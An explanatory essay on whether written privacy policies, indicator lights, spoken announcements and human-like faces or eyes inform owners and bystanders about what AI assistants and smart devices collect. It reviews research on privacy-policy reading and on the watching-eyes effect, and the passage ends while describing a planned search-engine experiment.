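# Do lights, voices and human-like cues tell people what an AI system collects?

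## What it takes for data collection to be transparent

AI assistants, smart glasses, home robots and software agents collect data about the people who use them and about others nearby. Some of it comes from cameras and microphones, and some from accounts, such as a calendar or inbox that a person lets an assistant open. The collection is transparent to someone who knows it is happening and knows enough about it to decide what to do.

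Privacy law in the United States relies mostly on *notice and choice*. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a model in which an organisation discloses its data practices in a privacy notice, and people choose by agreeing, objecting or simply continuing to use the service. In most other countries, the norm is opt-in consent. In theory, consumers compare policies and pick the services whose practices suit them, which rewards good firms and penalises bad ones. According to the legal scholar Ryan Calo in *Against Notice Skepticism in Privacy (and Elsewhere)* (2012), officials like the model because they fear that direct restrictions would hold back innovation, see notice as cheaper and easier to enforce, and know that people want different amounts of privacy, which makes any single legal minimum look arbitrary.

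Critics reply that few people read privacy policies and fewer understand them. Schaub, Balebako and colleagues add in *A Design Space for Effective Privacy Notices* that the problem is worse on wearables and smart home devices, whose interfaces leave little room for a notice. Software agents add another difficulty because they may pass sensitive data to companies their users have never heard of.

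The example throughout is an invented household assistant that sits on a kitchen shelf. It has a camera and a microphone, and its owner has given it access to an email account, a calendar and a shopping account. Products with this kind of account access are already on sale. Kochar and colleagues name Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, which can book a flight from start to finish without supervision. The owner chose the assistant and set it up, but a friend who comes to dinner had no part in either.

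### Four ways to inform people

The maker of the assistant could inform these two people in four ways. It could publish a written policy, which the owner probably scrolls past during set-up and the friend never sees. It could fit an indicator, a light, icon or sound that follows the state of a sensor, such as a ring that glows while the camera runs. It could have the assistant give a spoken disclosure, such as an announcement that video recording has started. Or it could give the assistant a human-like presence through a face, eyes, a voice or a personality, which might make people behave as though somebody were in the room. This last approach is a form of what Calo calls visceral notice, which informs people through the experience of using a product and not only through words or symbols.

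Written policies, spoken announcements and indicator lights differ in how much information they can convey and how easy they are to ignore. Lorrie Cranor, a computer scientist who studies usable security, separates notices, which describe an entity and include privacy policies, from status indicators, which report the state of a system and usually have only a few possible states. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor also places communications on a scale from passive, which are available but easy to overlook, to active, which interrupt people and make them pay attention. A written policy can hold any amount of detail but is very passive. A spoken announcement is more active because it interrupts people. A glowing ring on a device has perhaps three states, too few to convey details such as whether a contractor may watch a clip next month.

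### Capture and downstream use

Capture is the moment a system takes in data. Downstream use is everything that happens to the data afterwards, including storage, inference, human review, sharing and model training. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (Liu, Acs and Biczók, 2025) traces the path of data from a video doorbell, and the same could easily happen with a kitchen camera. The camera films dinner and uploads the footage to the maker's servers, the maker shares some clips with a subcontractor, and the owner posts one to a neighbourhood group.

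A recording light shows only whether a camera is filming. Liu and colleagues recount the case of Ring, Amazon's doorbell company, with which the US Federal Trade Commission settled in 2023 after finding that employees and contractors could open customers' videos without consent, and that some had downloaded videos for their own use. A working light on each camera would have accurately shown when it was filming, but not who watched the footage later. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes the same point about emotion recognition: telling users that the feature is present does little for their privacy if the data is then used in another context. Even specialists can miss parts of downstream use. Kochar and colleagues listed the controls that people should have over AI agents, then audited 30 AI products, and noticed only during the audit that they had left human review off the list.

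Account access is even harder to make transparent, because there is no sensor to attach a light to. Suppose the owner asks the assistant to book a trip. In the arrangement that Kochar and colleagues describe, the assistant reads the calendar and hands the booking to a travel company's agent, which passes the name and dates on to a hotel's agent. The travel agent, the hotel agent and the booking system are all outside systems that end up with the data, but the user typically knows only the assistant. The assistant may also hold data about the dinner guest before the guest comes within range of its camera, if the owner's calendar lists the guest for Friday evening.

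### The owner and the visitor

The guest is a bystander, a person whose data goes into a device that someone else owns or uses. *Bystander Privacy in Smart Homes* (Saqib, He and colleagues, 2025) reviews 63 papers and sorts bystanders by their relation to the home and to the device's owner. Some visit, such as guests, cleaners and short-term tenants, some live there, and others are neighbours or passers-by. Bystanders lack a say over the device, so a housemate without access to the settings counts, as does a teenager whose parents follow their movements through a smart door lock. Some bystanders in the reviewed studies did not know a device was there. Others knew but had no idea what it did with data, or had no control over it and little chance to refuse.

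Written policies do not fill that gap. Liu and colleagues read the policies of 20 brands of smart camera and doorbell. All 20 set out what data the products collect and what control the owner has. Eight partly met the test of offering non-users a practical way to learn about the recording and object to it, and the other 12 did not meet it at all. Several vendors instead tell owners to inform visitors, so guests depend on the host to remember and be considerate enough to tell them.

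For the kitchen assistant, the owner and the guest need overlapping but different information.

| Matter | What the owner needs to know | What a visitor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Which sensors the assistant has and which accounts it can open | That the device is there, and that it has a camera and a microphone |
| Current state | When the sensors run, including between requests | Whether they are running now, and whether a dark light means "off" or "standby" |
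| Content | Which messages, calendar entries and purchases it opens for a given task | Whether it stores faces or voices, and whether the owner's accounts hold the visitor's name or messages |
| Recipients | Which companies and agents receive data, and whether staff review recordings | Whether the owner, the maker's staff or anyone else can replay the evening |
| Storage and reuse | How long the maker keeps the data, and whether it trains models on it | How long a recording lasts, and whether the owner may share it |
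| Choice | Where the settings are, what stops working without access, and what to tell guests | Whom to ask, how to pause it, and whether it is possible to decline without leaving |

An indicator suits the row on current state. The rest of the table needs words, or somebody to ask.

### Five conditions for a meaningful signal

Cranor's framework lists the points at which a security message can fail between its sender and a person's behaviour. She adapted it from warnings researcher Michael Wogalter's model for safety warnings. Notice and choice also requires a decision based on enough information, which brings the number of conditions to five.

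The signal has to be accurate, so the ring should glow whenever the camera runs and at no other time. Both kinds of error matter, since a guest will assume the camera is off when the ring is dark. Faults and attackers can both make the signal wrong. Cranor cites a demonstration in which malicious websites made browsers display the padlock icon for a secure connection when there was none.

People have to notice a cue and attend to it long enough to take it in. The padlock failed here too, because most users in an eye-tracking study that Cranor cites never looked for it.

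People have to understand a cue, which for Cranor includes knowing what to do in response. Saqib and colleagues report that devices with several cues for different states confuse bystanders, especially about the difference between "off" and "standby".

The information people get about data collection has to be complete enough for the decision they are making. A guest about to share some gossip needs to know only that the microphone is live. The same guest deciding whether to let a child play in front of the camera needs to know where the footage goes and how long it stays there.

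Finally, the signal has to arrive while people still have a choice. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that one request to an AI agent can set off a cascade of smaller actions across several services, some of which may have stored the data before the user thinks of withdrawing consent. Other people may have no real choice from the start. In *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox*, Albayaydh, Flechais and Zhao (2026) studied smart homes in Jordan through 58 interviews, conducted in 2022 and 2025. Domestic workers may know that a camera is watching and still feel unable to object, and under the country's sponsorship system they cannot resign or change employers without their employer's written approval. For such a worker, the first four conditions can all hold, yet notice and choice can still achieve nothing, although knowing about the camera may help in other ways,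 such as in deciding where to take a phone call. Design can also narrow a choice. In *Designing Meaningful Privacy Choice Experiences for Users*, Feng, Yao and Sadeh (2021) list neutrality as a criterion for a meaningful privacy choice and give hidden and pre-selected options as examples of manipulative design.

A signal properly informs someone only if it is true, noticed, understood, complete and open. The share of encounters in which all five conditions hold cannot exceed the share in which the least often met condition holds, and it is usually well below that. If each condition held for 90 percent of the people for whom the earlier ones held, the signal would inform about 59 percent of people (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

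Suppose that 40 of every 100 guests notice the glowing ring, and that 60 of every 100 would know what it meant if they saw it. If noticing and understanding are unrelated, 24 guests both notice the ring and understand it. If the 40 who notice it are the same 40 who would misread it, none do. Teaching everyone what the ring means could raise the figure to 40 at most.

Real figures can be lower than these. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues examined the list of permissions that Android phones displayed in 2011 before a user installed an app. They surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In both groups, 17 percent paid attention to the list during a given installation. Only 3 percent of the online group answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Multiplying the two percentages would not give the share of people informed, because the quiz also went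 to people who never looked at the list. Each is still an upper limit on that share, so even a list that every reader understood would have informed at most 17 percent of people at a given installation. The 3 percent depends on a strict pass mark, and 24 percent of the laboratory group showed competent, if imperfect, comprehension.

Cranor warns that her steps are not strictly linear and that people may skip or repeat some of them. The ceiling still holds, because it requires only that all five conditions be met, in any order. But it applies to one signal at a time, so a guest whose host mentioned the camera at the door does not need to notice the light.

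### What studies measure

Studies of cues measure at least six outcomes, which are easy to confuse. With the kitchen assistant, a researcher could ask guests afterwards whether they saw the ring (noticing) or quiz them on what it meant (comprehension). The guests could rate how watched they felt and how much they trusted the device, or say which kind of signal they would prefer (stated preference). The researcher could also count the personal details they revealed during the meal (amount disclosed).

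Measures of noticing and comprehension test links in the chain directly, while the other four measures do so at best indirectly. For example, Thakkar, He and colleagues (2022), in *It would probably turn into a social faux-pas*, asked users and bystanders about several ways of making people aware of data collection. Participants saw a data dashboard as a way for bystanders to depend less on the owner, and found an ambient light pleasantly unobtrusive. That is a good reason to want a light, but it isn't evidence that guests would see it, and an unobtrusive light may be easier to miss. Self-reports of behaviour need similar care. In the Android research, most online respondents claimed to have abandoned an installation at least once because of permissions, but only 20 percent of laboratory participants could give concrete details of having done so.

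A privacy notice can make people more trusting because they misunderstand it. Calo cites survey research in which a majority of Californian adults took the existence of a privacy policy to mean that the law or the company limited what could happen to their data.

Researchers can count how much people disclose, but that amount doesn't reliably show whether people understand what a system collects. Guests who say less in front of an assistant with eyes may be holding back for other reasons. Calo notes that a formal-looking website puts visitors on guard about what they reveal, though they can't learn from its layout what the site does with data. A careful firm with a formal design would therefore collect less than a careless firm with a friendly one. Knowledge can also lead people to disclose more. According to a Carnegie Mellon University account of research on privacy notices, companies came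 to understand that consumers share more when they are confident they know how a firm will use the information and expect to benefit.

A better test is whether people's caution depends on what the system does with their data. Two versions of the kitchen assistant could have the same friendly face, while one deletes everything within the hour and the other uploads every conversation for model training. If guests hold back equally in front of both, the face has changed their behaviour without helping them tell which one they are talking to.

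## What written privacy policies achieve

Firms already publish written policies, so a light, a voice or a face is worth adding only if it informs people better or covers something the policy leaves out. A policy can contain all the detail people need to make a decision, but it does badly on the other conditions, mainly because hardly anyone opens one. There is also evidence that the words "privacy policy" alone give people a false idea of their rights.

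### The cost of reading

McDonald and Cranor (2008), in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, estimated how much time Americans would spend reading, once a year, the privacy policy of every website they visited. They counted the words in the policies of the 75 most popular sites and took 2,514 words as the typical length. A policy that long takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a usual speed for someone with a high school education.

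Using figures from the audience-measurement company Nielsen, McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American internet user visited 171 different sites in March 2008. Nielsen had no yearly count, so they multiplied by twelve and, because people return to many of the same sites, cut the result by about a third for sites visited at work and a quarter for those visited at home. They valued an hour at work at twice the average wage, since employers also pay overheads, and an hour at home at a quarter of the average wage.

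| Step | At work | At home | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different sites in a month | 59 | 112 | 171 |
| Different sites in a year | 467 | 995 | 1,462 |
| Hours of reading, at ten minutes a policy | 78 | 166 | 244 |
| Value of an hour | $35.86 | $4.48 | |
| Yearly cost per person | $2,791 | $743 | $3,534 |

For the 221 million Americans then online, this comes to about 54 billion hours and $781 billion a year, three times what Americans spent on online shopping in 2007. Skimming each policy for the answer to a single question would still take 154 hours per person. (The paper's conclusion gives about 201 hours, a figure between the estimates for skimming and for reading.)

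The allowance for repeat visits is the least certain of these numbers. McDonald and Cranor derived it by comparing Nielsen's weekly and monthly counts and assuming that the same pattern would hold between months and years. But the argument holds with far fewer than 1,462 sites. Someone who visited the same 171 sites all year would still need more than 28 hours to read each policy once, slightly more time than the average American taxpayer spent on federal income tax in 2000. Neither reading estimate includes time for comparing rival firms' policies, although notice and choice relies on people doing that.

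### How many people read

Almost nobody spends the time needed to read a privacy policy. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 students to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Seventy-four percent chose a "quick join" option and never opened the privacy policy. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone then saw the terms of service, which allowed NameDrop to pass data to the US National Security Agency and to employers, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Of all the students, 93 percent agreed to the terms, and 98 percent missed these clauses.

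A second experiment is closer to the case of the kitchen assistant because one of its trick clauses concerned cameras and microphones. For *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), the same two researchers recruited 500 Americans aged 50 or over and told them they were reviewing NameDrop before its launch. The privacy policy gave the company the right to turn on the camera or microphone of any device at any time and record without further notice. Of the 500, 388 agreed without opening the policy. It was 7,727 words long, and half of the 112 who opened it left within about 24 seconds. Afterwards the researchers asked everyone to describe any concerns about the documents. One person mentioned the camera and microphone clause, and four mentioned a clause in the terms of service that required users to give up a kidney.

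These figures count people who mentioned a clause when asked an open question, and some people may have seen the kidney clause and taken it for a joke. People on a paid survey panel also have little reason to care about the terms of a site they will never use. Still, only 22 percent opened the policy, so no more than that could have learned from it that NameDrop might record them. The 112 people who opened it were more cautious, and 43 of them turned it down. But those 43 spent no longer on the text than the people who accepted it, so they may have been warier to begin with.

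Tracking of real users suggests that the experiments, if anything, overstate how much people read. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study of more than 48,000 visitors to software sellers' websites. Fewer than 0.2 percent opened the terms of service, and those who did stayed for about 30 seconds. Surveys such as Pew Research Center's *Nearly 6 in 10 Americans frequently skip reading privacy policies* (2023) show more reading because they rely on people's own accounts. In the NameDrop experiment, 78 percent of the older adults agreed without opening the policy, but only 57 percent of those who gave a clear answer afterwards said that they at least sometimes did this.

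Length is only part of the reason people don't read privacy policies. In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, also titled *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar (2016) describes participants who wanted to catch up with friends and saw the policy as an obstacle. One called the policies a "hassle" when the site existed for "something much more interesting". Obar concludes that making policies shorter, simpler or easier to find would not be enough, because people have no clear incentive to read them.

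### What people take a policy to mean

A privacy policy can affect people who never open it. *Privacy Policies* (Schneier, 2008) reprints Chris Hoofnagle and Jennifer King's summary of their survey of Californians about online privacy. A majority believed that if a website had a privacy policy, they had the right to make the site delete their data, to sue for damages and to be told about security breaches. Hoofnagle and King concluded that consumers treat the phrase "privacy policy" as a kind of "quality seal", and that website operators have little incentive to correct them. They wanted to reserve the term for firms that provide the protections people expect.

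National surveys found the same mistake. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compared six surveys of American internet users from 2003 to 2015. Depending on the year and the wording, between 54 and 73 percent of those who gave an answer wrongly thought that a privacy policy meant a company would keep their information to itself, or would at least ask before sharing it. *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023) put a similar statement to 2,014 adults in 2022. Of these, 33 percent thought it was true, 44 percent knew it was false and 23 percent didn't know. Leaving out the don't-knows, as the earlier comparison did, 43 percent were wrong, down from 63 percent in 2015. Part of the fall may be due to the university's switch from telephone surveys to a mostly online one in 2022. Even so, more than half of the 2022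 sample did not know the statement was false.

Many people are also unaware of policies that protect their privacy. In the same survey, only 37 percent knew that Ring had a policy against giving recordings to law enforcement without the homeowner's permission, and half said they didn't know whether it did.

By contrast, experiments by the marketing researcher Aaron Brough and three colleagues suggest that prominently displaying detailed privacy protections can drive customers away. Beck and Sanwal summarise the work and interview the team in *The Bulletproof Glass Effect*. The researchers found this effect in a field experiment with real customers, which varied how visible a privacy notice was, and again in survey experiments. It held even when the notice emphasised strong protection or left out practices that might worry people. Brough and colleagues compare this to bulletproof glass in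 a house, which makes a visitor wonder how safe the neighbourhood is. Managers mostly expected notices to reassure customers. The notices did help when customers already had a reason to distrust the firm.

The two sets of findings are compatible if people react differently to a link at the foot of a page than to formal text they are shown directly. People who never click the link may feel safe because a policy exists, while people who see the text on the way to the checkout may start to wonder why the firm needs it. This explanation is a guess, since neither group of researchers tested both situations on the same people.

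Neither reaction seems to depend much on what the firm does with data. Brough and colleagues also tried adding a "benevolence cue" to a notice, a short assurance that the company cares about its customers' privacy. In one 22-word notice, the cue took up six words and gave no information about data. With the cue, people were still more interested in buying than people who saw no notice at all. These experiments measured trust, feelings of vulnerability and interest in buying, so they can't show whether customers who were put off understood the firm's practices any better than those who weren't.

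### Shorter texts, labels and videos

Most privacy policies require a college reading level and some skill with legal jargon, as McDonald, Reeder and colleagues note in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies*. Researchers and industry groups have tried to make them easier to read with standard formats, such as layered policies, which put a short form on top of the full text.

Shortening a privacy policy saves less time than the cut in words would suggest. For their cost estimate, McDonald and Cranor also timed 212 people online as they answered five questions about a policy, such as whether it let the company put them on a marketing list. The policies ranged from 928 to 6,329 words. Median times ranged from 18 to 26 minutes, so a policy one-seventh as long saved people at most eight minutes. Reading 928 words takes less than four minutes, so people spent most of their time looking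 for answers and working out what the text meant. An earlier test with the same short policy found a time of only about six minutes, but it excluded the first question, which is usually the slowest.

People are more likely to look at a short text when it is shown to them directly than when it is only linked. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a 2013 study in which almost 80 percent of the people who got only a link agreed without clicking on it. People who were shown the 451-word statement looked at it for close to a minute, about half the time it takes to read. In *Do Privacy Policies Matter?*, a bachelor's thesis by Gautam (2025), a summarised policy did not significantly improve people's understanding of a mental health chatbot. This result is less informative because the study had 26 participants and, by its own calculation, needed 204.

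Privacy labels are modelled on the nutrition tables on food packaging. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed a one-page version in 2009, and Apple's and Google's app stores later introduced their own, which show every app's data practices in the same format. Developers fill in the app store labels themselves, and not always accurately. According to Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, the *Washington Post* checked some of Apple's labels in January 2021, found inaccurate claims and suggested that the labels gave users a false sense of security. Google acknowledged that false information was hard to find, and both companies said they would try to make the labels accurate.

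A newspaper's spot check of one store, soon after its labels appeared, is thin support for the conclusion by Turow, Lelkes and colleagues that labels don't work. The check found that some labels were false, but it didn't measure how many, or whether people would learn from accurate ones. The researchers also argue that a standard label is too simple to give people real insight into complicated data practices. They are right about the full range of what happens to data after it is collected, but many decisions need less information. A label that accurately stated whether the kitchen assistant uploads recordings, and how long the maker keeps them, would be enough for many buyers.

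Seals of approval are simpler still, but their record is worse. The company TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies and required its members to meet some basic standards. McDonald and Cranor cite a study that found sites with the TRUSTe seal typically had less protective policies than sites without it.

Videos get more attention than text, but research on them has mostly measured things other than understanding. For *Optimizing Privacy Policy Videos to Mitigate the Privacy Policy Paradox* (2018), Keith, Fredericksen and colleagues invented a phone app called Sharing Tree that would collect its users' location, social network and financial data. They made 216 versions of a short animated video that introduced the app and, in most versions, its data practices. Each of 1,165 participants watched one version, believing it to be a commercial, and could then register for the app. The researchers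 counted how many of the registration form's many optional questions, such as income and relationship status, people answered.

Keith and colleagues judged videos with a female narrator, vibrant colours and light music the most effective, meaning that viewers saw less risk or more benefit and gave away more data. They had expected bright colours to work partly by making viewers pay less attention to privacy risks. Some viewers heard that the app shared data with nobody and others that it shared data with "partners", and the researchers allowed for this when they analysed the effect of style. Music, colour and voice therefore changed people's reactions independently of what the app did. Firms could use such videos to explain their practices, or just as easily to put customers at ease. The researchers acknowledge that providers may use their results to minimise perceived risk, and that regulators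 may use them to set limits.

### What AI developers' policies contain

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) tracked changes in the privacy policies of companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Like other privacy policies, these are long, require college-level reading and remain highly vague. Developers mostly edit the passages about the data they collect themselves and those for particular countries or audiences, mainly in response to new products and action by regulators. An owner who read the kitchen assistant's policy during set-up would therefore probably have to read it again after the next big update.

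Jennifer King, who had surveyed the Californians, later led *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), a study that coded the privacy policies of six leading US developers against categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six appear to train their models on users' chats by default, and some keep the chats indefinitely. The material can include uploaded files and sensitive details such as health and biometric data. Four of the six also appear to train on children's chats, which matters for a device in a family kitchen. King and colleagues themselves use the word "appear", and if privacy researchers have to hedge about what a company does, an ordinary reader has little chance of being sure.

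Stanford (2025) reports that some of the six developers let consumers opt out of training and others don't. It also reports that Anthropic had just begun to train on conversations with its chatbot, Claude, unless the customer opted out. If most people agree to a policy without opening it, as they did with NameDrop, the default probably decides whether most people's chats are used for training.

Household assistants have had less scrutiny. De Clark, Bobkova and Shrestha (2026), in *Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices*, audited Google Home, Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri against the principles of Canada's privacy law. Siri scored highest on compliance, and Alexa was less clear than the others about how long it keeps data. They also found that a setting for whether Apple may use recordings to improve Siri was outside the assistant's main menu. The audit had three evaluators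 and three young testers, so it is better evidence of particular problems like this one than of how the products rank.

AI agents increase the number of privacy policies that apply to a single request. Turow, Lelkes and colleagues cite Solon Barocas and Helen Nissenbaum's argument that a firm's policy often doesn't match those of the third parties it shares data with, and that policies change with little or no warning. Booking a trip through the kitchen assistant involves four parties, including the assistant's maker. If each had a policy as long as NameDrop's, reading all four would take about two hours, and the owner would first have to find out who the parties were.

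### The case for written text

A written policy still has advantages that a light or a voice lacks, and most of them don't require customers to read it. One is that it can reveal a quality buyers couldn't otherwise judge. Buyers can see a product's colour before they pay, but without a label they can't judge the nutritional content of food even after eating it. McDonald and Cranor argue that a privacy policy can work like a nutrition label, because it lets people check how a firm treats data before they hand any over. One careful reader can do this for many others, for example by writing a product review.

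A written policy also remains available after someone has left the device. A dinner guest who starts to worry the next morning can look up the maker's policy, while the light on the device shows only what it is doing now. Because policies are permanent and public, outsiders can examine them in bulk for legal compliance and for gaps, which they could not do with indicator lights. Vu-Minh, Nguyen and Tran (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Privacy Policies in Large Language Models*, scored the policies of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, for compliance with privacy law. Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *What Users Ask, Policies Miss*, extracted 4,994 privacy concerns about five providers from 1,531 Reddit threads and checked whether the providers' policies addressed them.

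Software can read policies as well. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, a web standard from the early 2000s, let sites publish their policies in a form that a browser could compare with its user's preferences. Popular browsers supported it, but according to McDonald and Cranor, most users were unfamiliar with it.

Publishing a policy also commits a company to what it says. McDonald and Cranor point out that the US Federal Trade Commission could hold a company to its published policy even if nothing had required the company to publish one. Similarly, the *Washington Post* could show that some app-store labels were wrong because they contained definite claims about what apps did.

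How useful a written privacy policy is depends on how specific it is. If the maker of a kitchen assistant commits to deleting recordings within 30 days, an engineer or a court can find out whether it does, but there is almost nothing to check if it promises only to keep them for as long as it needs them. The vagueness of AI developers' policies therefore hurts the people who never read them as well as the few who do.

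## Whether a human-like presence makes people more careful

Visceral notice informs people through the experience of using a product, such as hearing a camera click or feeling watched by a face on a screen. Calo made the case for it in 2012. It avoids the main weakness of a written policy, which is that people have to open it. Later research on faces and eyes gives that part of the idea little support. Pictures of eyes have at most a small effect on behaviour, and in a large European privacy experiment, the only significant effect of a human-like character on disclosure was to increase it.

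### The case for visceral notice

Calo says it makes sense to try every kind of notice before giving up on it, because regulators are reluctant to restrict data use directly and would have few other options. Calo also argues that words are only one way of taking in information. Someone who stubs a toe learns at once where the injury is and how bad it is, but people would soon tune out a stream of written alerts with the same content. Road engineers use the same principle when they cut rumble strips into a road that is about to narrow, instead of putting up another sign.

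Experience of this kind changes a person's mental model, meaning the expectations and assumptions they bring to a product. A privacy notice is also meant to correct mistaken expectations. Calo therefore argues that if an experience changes people's understanding in the way a written warning would have, the law need not treat the two differently. Calo recommends no particular rule and asks only for proper tests of such designs before anyone gives up on notice.

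One of the three forms of visceral notice uses people's familiarity with an older technology. Film cameras clicked, and often flashed, so people knew when someone had photographed them. Digital cameras don't need to click, and many are hidden inside phones. Lawmakers in Japan and the United States proposed that camera phones play a shutter sound loud enough for the subject to hear. The American proposal was a 2009 bill called the Camera Predator Alert Act. Researchers at Microsoft designed a similar cue for computers, an animation of whatever the camera or microphone was collecting. It included on-screen blinds, because people already know that pulling down a blind gives them privacy.

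Another way to inform people is to show them what a company has done with their own data, whereas a privacy policy describes what it might do with anyone's. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, ran a testing programme that collected data on the browser's performance. Users saw a report of the data and had to approve the transfer before any of it left their computers. Google let people see, change or delete the interests it had guessed for them in order to choose advertisements. Calo concedes that people should ideally know how their data will be used before they share it, but argues that someone who finds out later can at least leave or stop sharing.

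Faces and eyes rely on psychological reactions that most people share. According to Calo, people who meet a machine with a voice, eyes or some other human feature react in many ways as if a person were there, even when they know there isn't one. For example, they feel observed and judged. Calo imagines every advertising network having a cartoon character that runs onto the bottom of the screen whenever the network is tracking the user. The user could click on the character to opt out.

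These designs differ greatly in how much people can learn from them. Unless someone has altered the phone, the shutter sound plays when it takes a picture and at no other time, so a person who hears it learns that a picture was just taken. But the sound comes too late for them to step out of the frame, and it doesn't indicate where the picture will go. Mozilla's report reached only the person whose data it was, but it showed them the actual data while they could still refuse. Unless the maker links the kitchen assistant's face to what the device is doing, the face looks the same when the camera is running, when it is off, and when a contractor is watching last week's clips.

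Calo recognizes that a formal-looking web page makes no particular claim about the world, and only puts people in the alert state they might have reached by learning the facts. Most of the supporting studies measured what people did, such as paying for coffee or leaving a question blank. Their results could therefore be examples of what economists call a nudge, a design that steers behaviour without taking away options. Calo sets a stricter standard, that a privacy notice should aim to make people aware of data collection rather than just get them to disclose less. To meet that standard, a face has to leave people with more accurate beliefs about their data, as well as making them feel or act differently.

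### The early experiments

The psychological evidence in 2012 looked encouraging. Calo cites a 1996 study by Lee Sproull and colleagues in which people answering an online questionnaire skipped sensitive questions and promoted themselves more when the interface looked like a person, much as people tend to do with a human interviewer. The result is also a reason not to read too much into a count of disclosures, since people who felt observed withheld some information and presented some of it more favorably.

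A survey's design can change people's answers even without a human-like presence. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave one version of a personal survey bright colours, a devil emoticon and the heading "How BAD R U???", and another version subdued colours, a sober title and an official-looking seal. People answered personal questions more honestly in the casual version, although it did not promise them better protection. Calo notes that children's websites tend to be the most casual of all, and that some of those the Federal Trade Commission examined used fictional characters to ask children the questions.

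In the best-known study, Melissa Bateson and colleagues put pictures above an honesty box in a university tea room, where people paid for their drinks on trust. People paid more when the pictures showed eyes than when they showed flowers. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations*, a later and more sceptical paper, lists subsequent findings that images of eyes reduced littering and bicycle theft, and increased voter turnout and gifts to charity. In economic games, three dots arranged like a face seemed to be enough to affect behaviour. The usual explanation is the evolutionary legacy hypothesis, that people evolved to react to eyes as though their reputation were at stake, whether or not anyone is looking.

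The coffee study is awkward support for a privacy notice because the eyes were in a photograph, so people who paid because they felt observed were responding to a false signal. If a cue has the same effect with and without an observer, people can't use it to tell whether they are being observed.

### Replications of the watching-eyes effect

Northover, Pedersen and colleagues (2017) found no evidence that artificial signs of being watched made people more generous. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* reports two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. One covered how much money people gave and, according to the British Psychological Society, combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants. The other covered whether people gave anything at all.

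Nettle (2022), one of the coffee researchers, defended the effect in *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, pointing out that the analysis had by design left out studies like theirs. Nettle argued that eyes might have only a fragile, passing effect in economic games and still have a real one in a tea room, so more laboratory replications would not settle the matter. Nettle is right about what the meta-analyses covered, but field studies have also failed to find the effect. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, tested the idea outside the laboratory and found no increase in altruistic behavior. Northover, in an account of the meta-analyses, accepts that the effect may depend on circumstances, but thinks people should believe in a conditional effect only once large studies have repeatedly reproduced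 it.

Newer experiments have mostly added to the doubts. *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* found no such evidence among people recruited from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. *No effect of ‘watching eyes’* tested 355 people in the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to share with another. Some saw images of eyes, some saw none, and some made their choice in public. The sample gave the researchers a 95 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as one an earlier study had reported, but they found no effect. The people who chose in public felt more observed than the others but gave no more.

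Eye cues still have a small effect across a broader range of behaviour. *How do eye cues affect behaviors* (2023) pooled 91 articles and found a log odds ratio of 0.231, meaning eye cues raised the odds of the behaviour under study by about a quarter (e^0.231 ≈ 1.26). If half of all people would pay for their coffee without the eyes, about 56 percent would pay with them. Measured as a difference between averages, the effect was 0.117 standard deviations. Eyes may also be better at preventing bad behaviour than at encouraging good behaviour. One meta-analysis of 15 experiments on antisocial acts found a 35 percent lower risk when eye images were present.

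Neither charity nor bicycle theft is a close match for privacy. Someone who declines to give a search engine a birth date is not behaving well or badly, and there is no obvious social norm that feeling watched would make them follow. A person who feels watched and wants to seem cooperative might even answer more questions.

Another person's gaze may affect people only when they feel that the person can see them. In *Autonomic and facial electromyographic responses to watching eyes*, Chen, Helminen and colleagues (2024) measured participants' skin conductance and heart rate while showing them a person who looked either straight at them or away. Both responses were stronger for the direct gaze, but only when participants felt that the person was watching them. The direction of the gaze made no difference when they believed the person could not see them, or when the person appeared in a recorded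 video. Eye tracking showed that participants looked at the person in much the same way in all three situations, so inattention doesn't explain the result.

*Revisiting the Watching-Eyes Effect in the Ultimatum Game* also found no consistent effect of eye images in two online studies. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. The paper's discussion suggests that eye images may only have an effect in settings where observation is credible.

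If people react mainly to the belief that somebody can see them, a face works poorly as a notice, because it relies on people already believing what the notice should tell them. A dinner guest who already thinks the kitchen assistant is recording may become more careful in front of its eyes, but a guest who thinks it is an ornament may not, even though that guest is the one who needs the information.

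### Groom and Calo's search engine

Victoria Groom, a researcher in human-computer interaction, and Calo ran an experiment on visceral notice. The legal blog barnoldlaw (2012) reprints the plan for their study, *Reversing the Privacy Paradox*, and part of its conclusion. They planned to recruit about 120 people online, ask them to evaluate a new search engine, and have them use it to answer a quiz. Each person would see one of eight versions of the site. Three were a plain control, a version linking to an ordinary privacy policy and a version linking to a simplified policy. The other five would use visceral designs based on self-awareness, informality and human-like features.

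The design suited Calo's standard better than most studies of eyes did. Groom and Calo planned to record whether people gave personal details, such as their home town, and admitted to incriminating acts, such as downloading pirated music. They would also ask people afterwards what they thought the site did with their data. They expected visceral notices to make those beliefs more accurate and to reduce disclosure.

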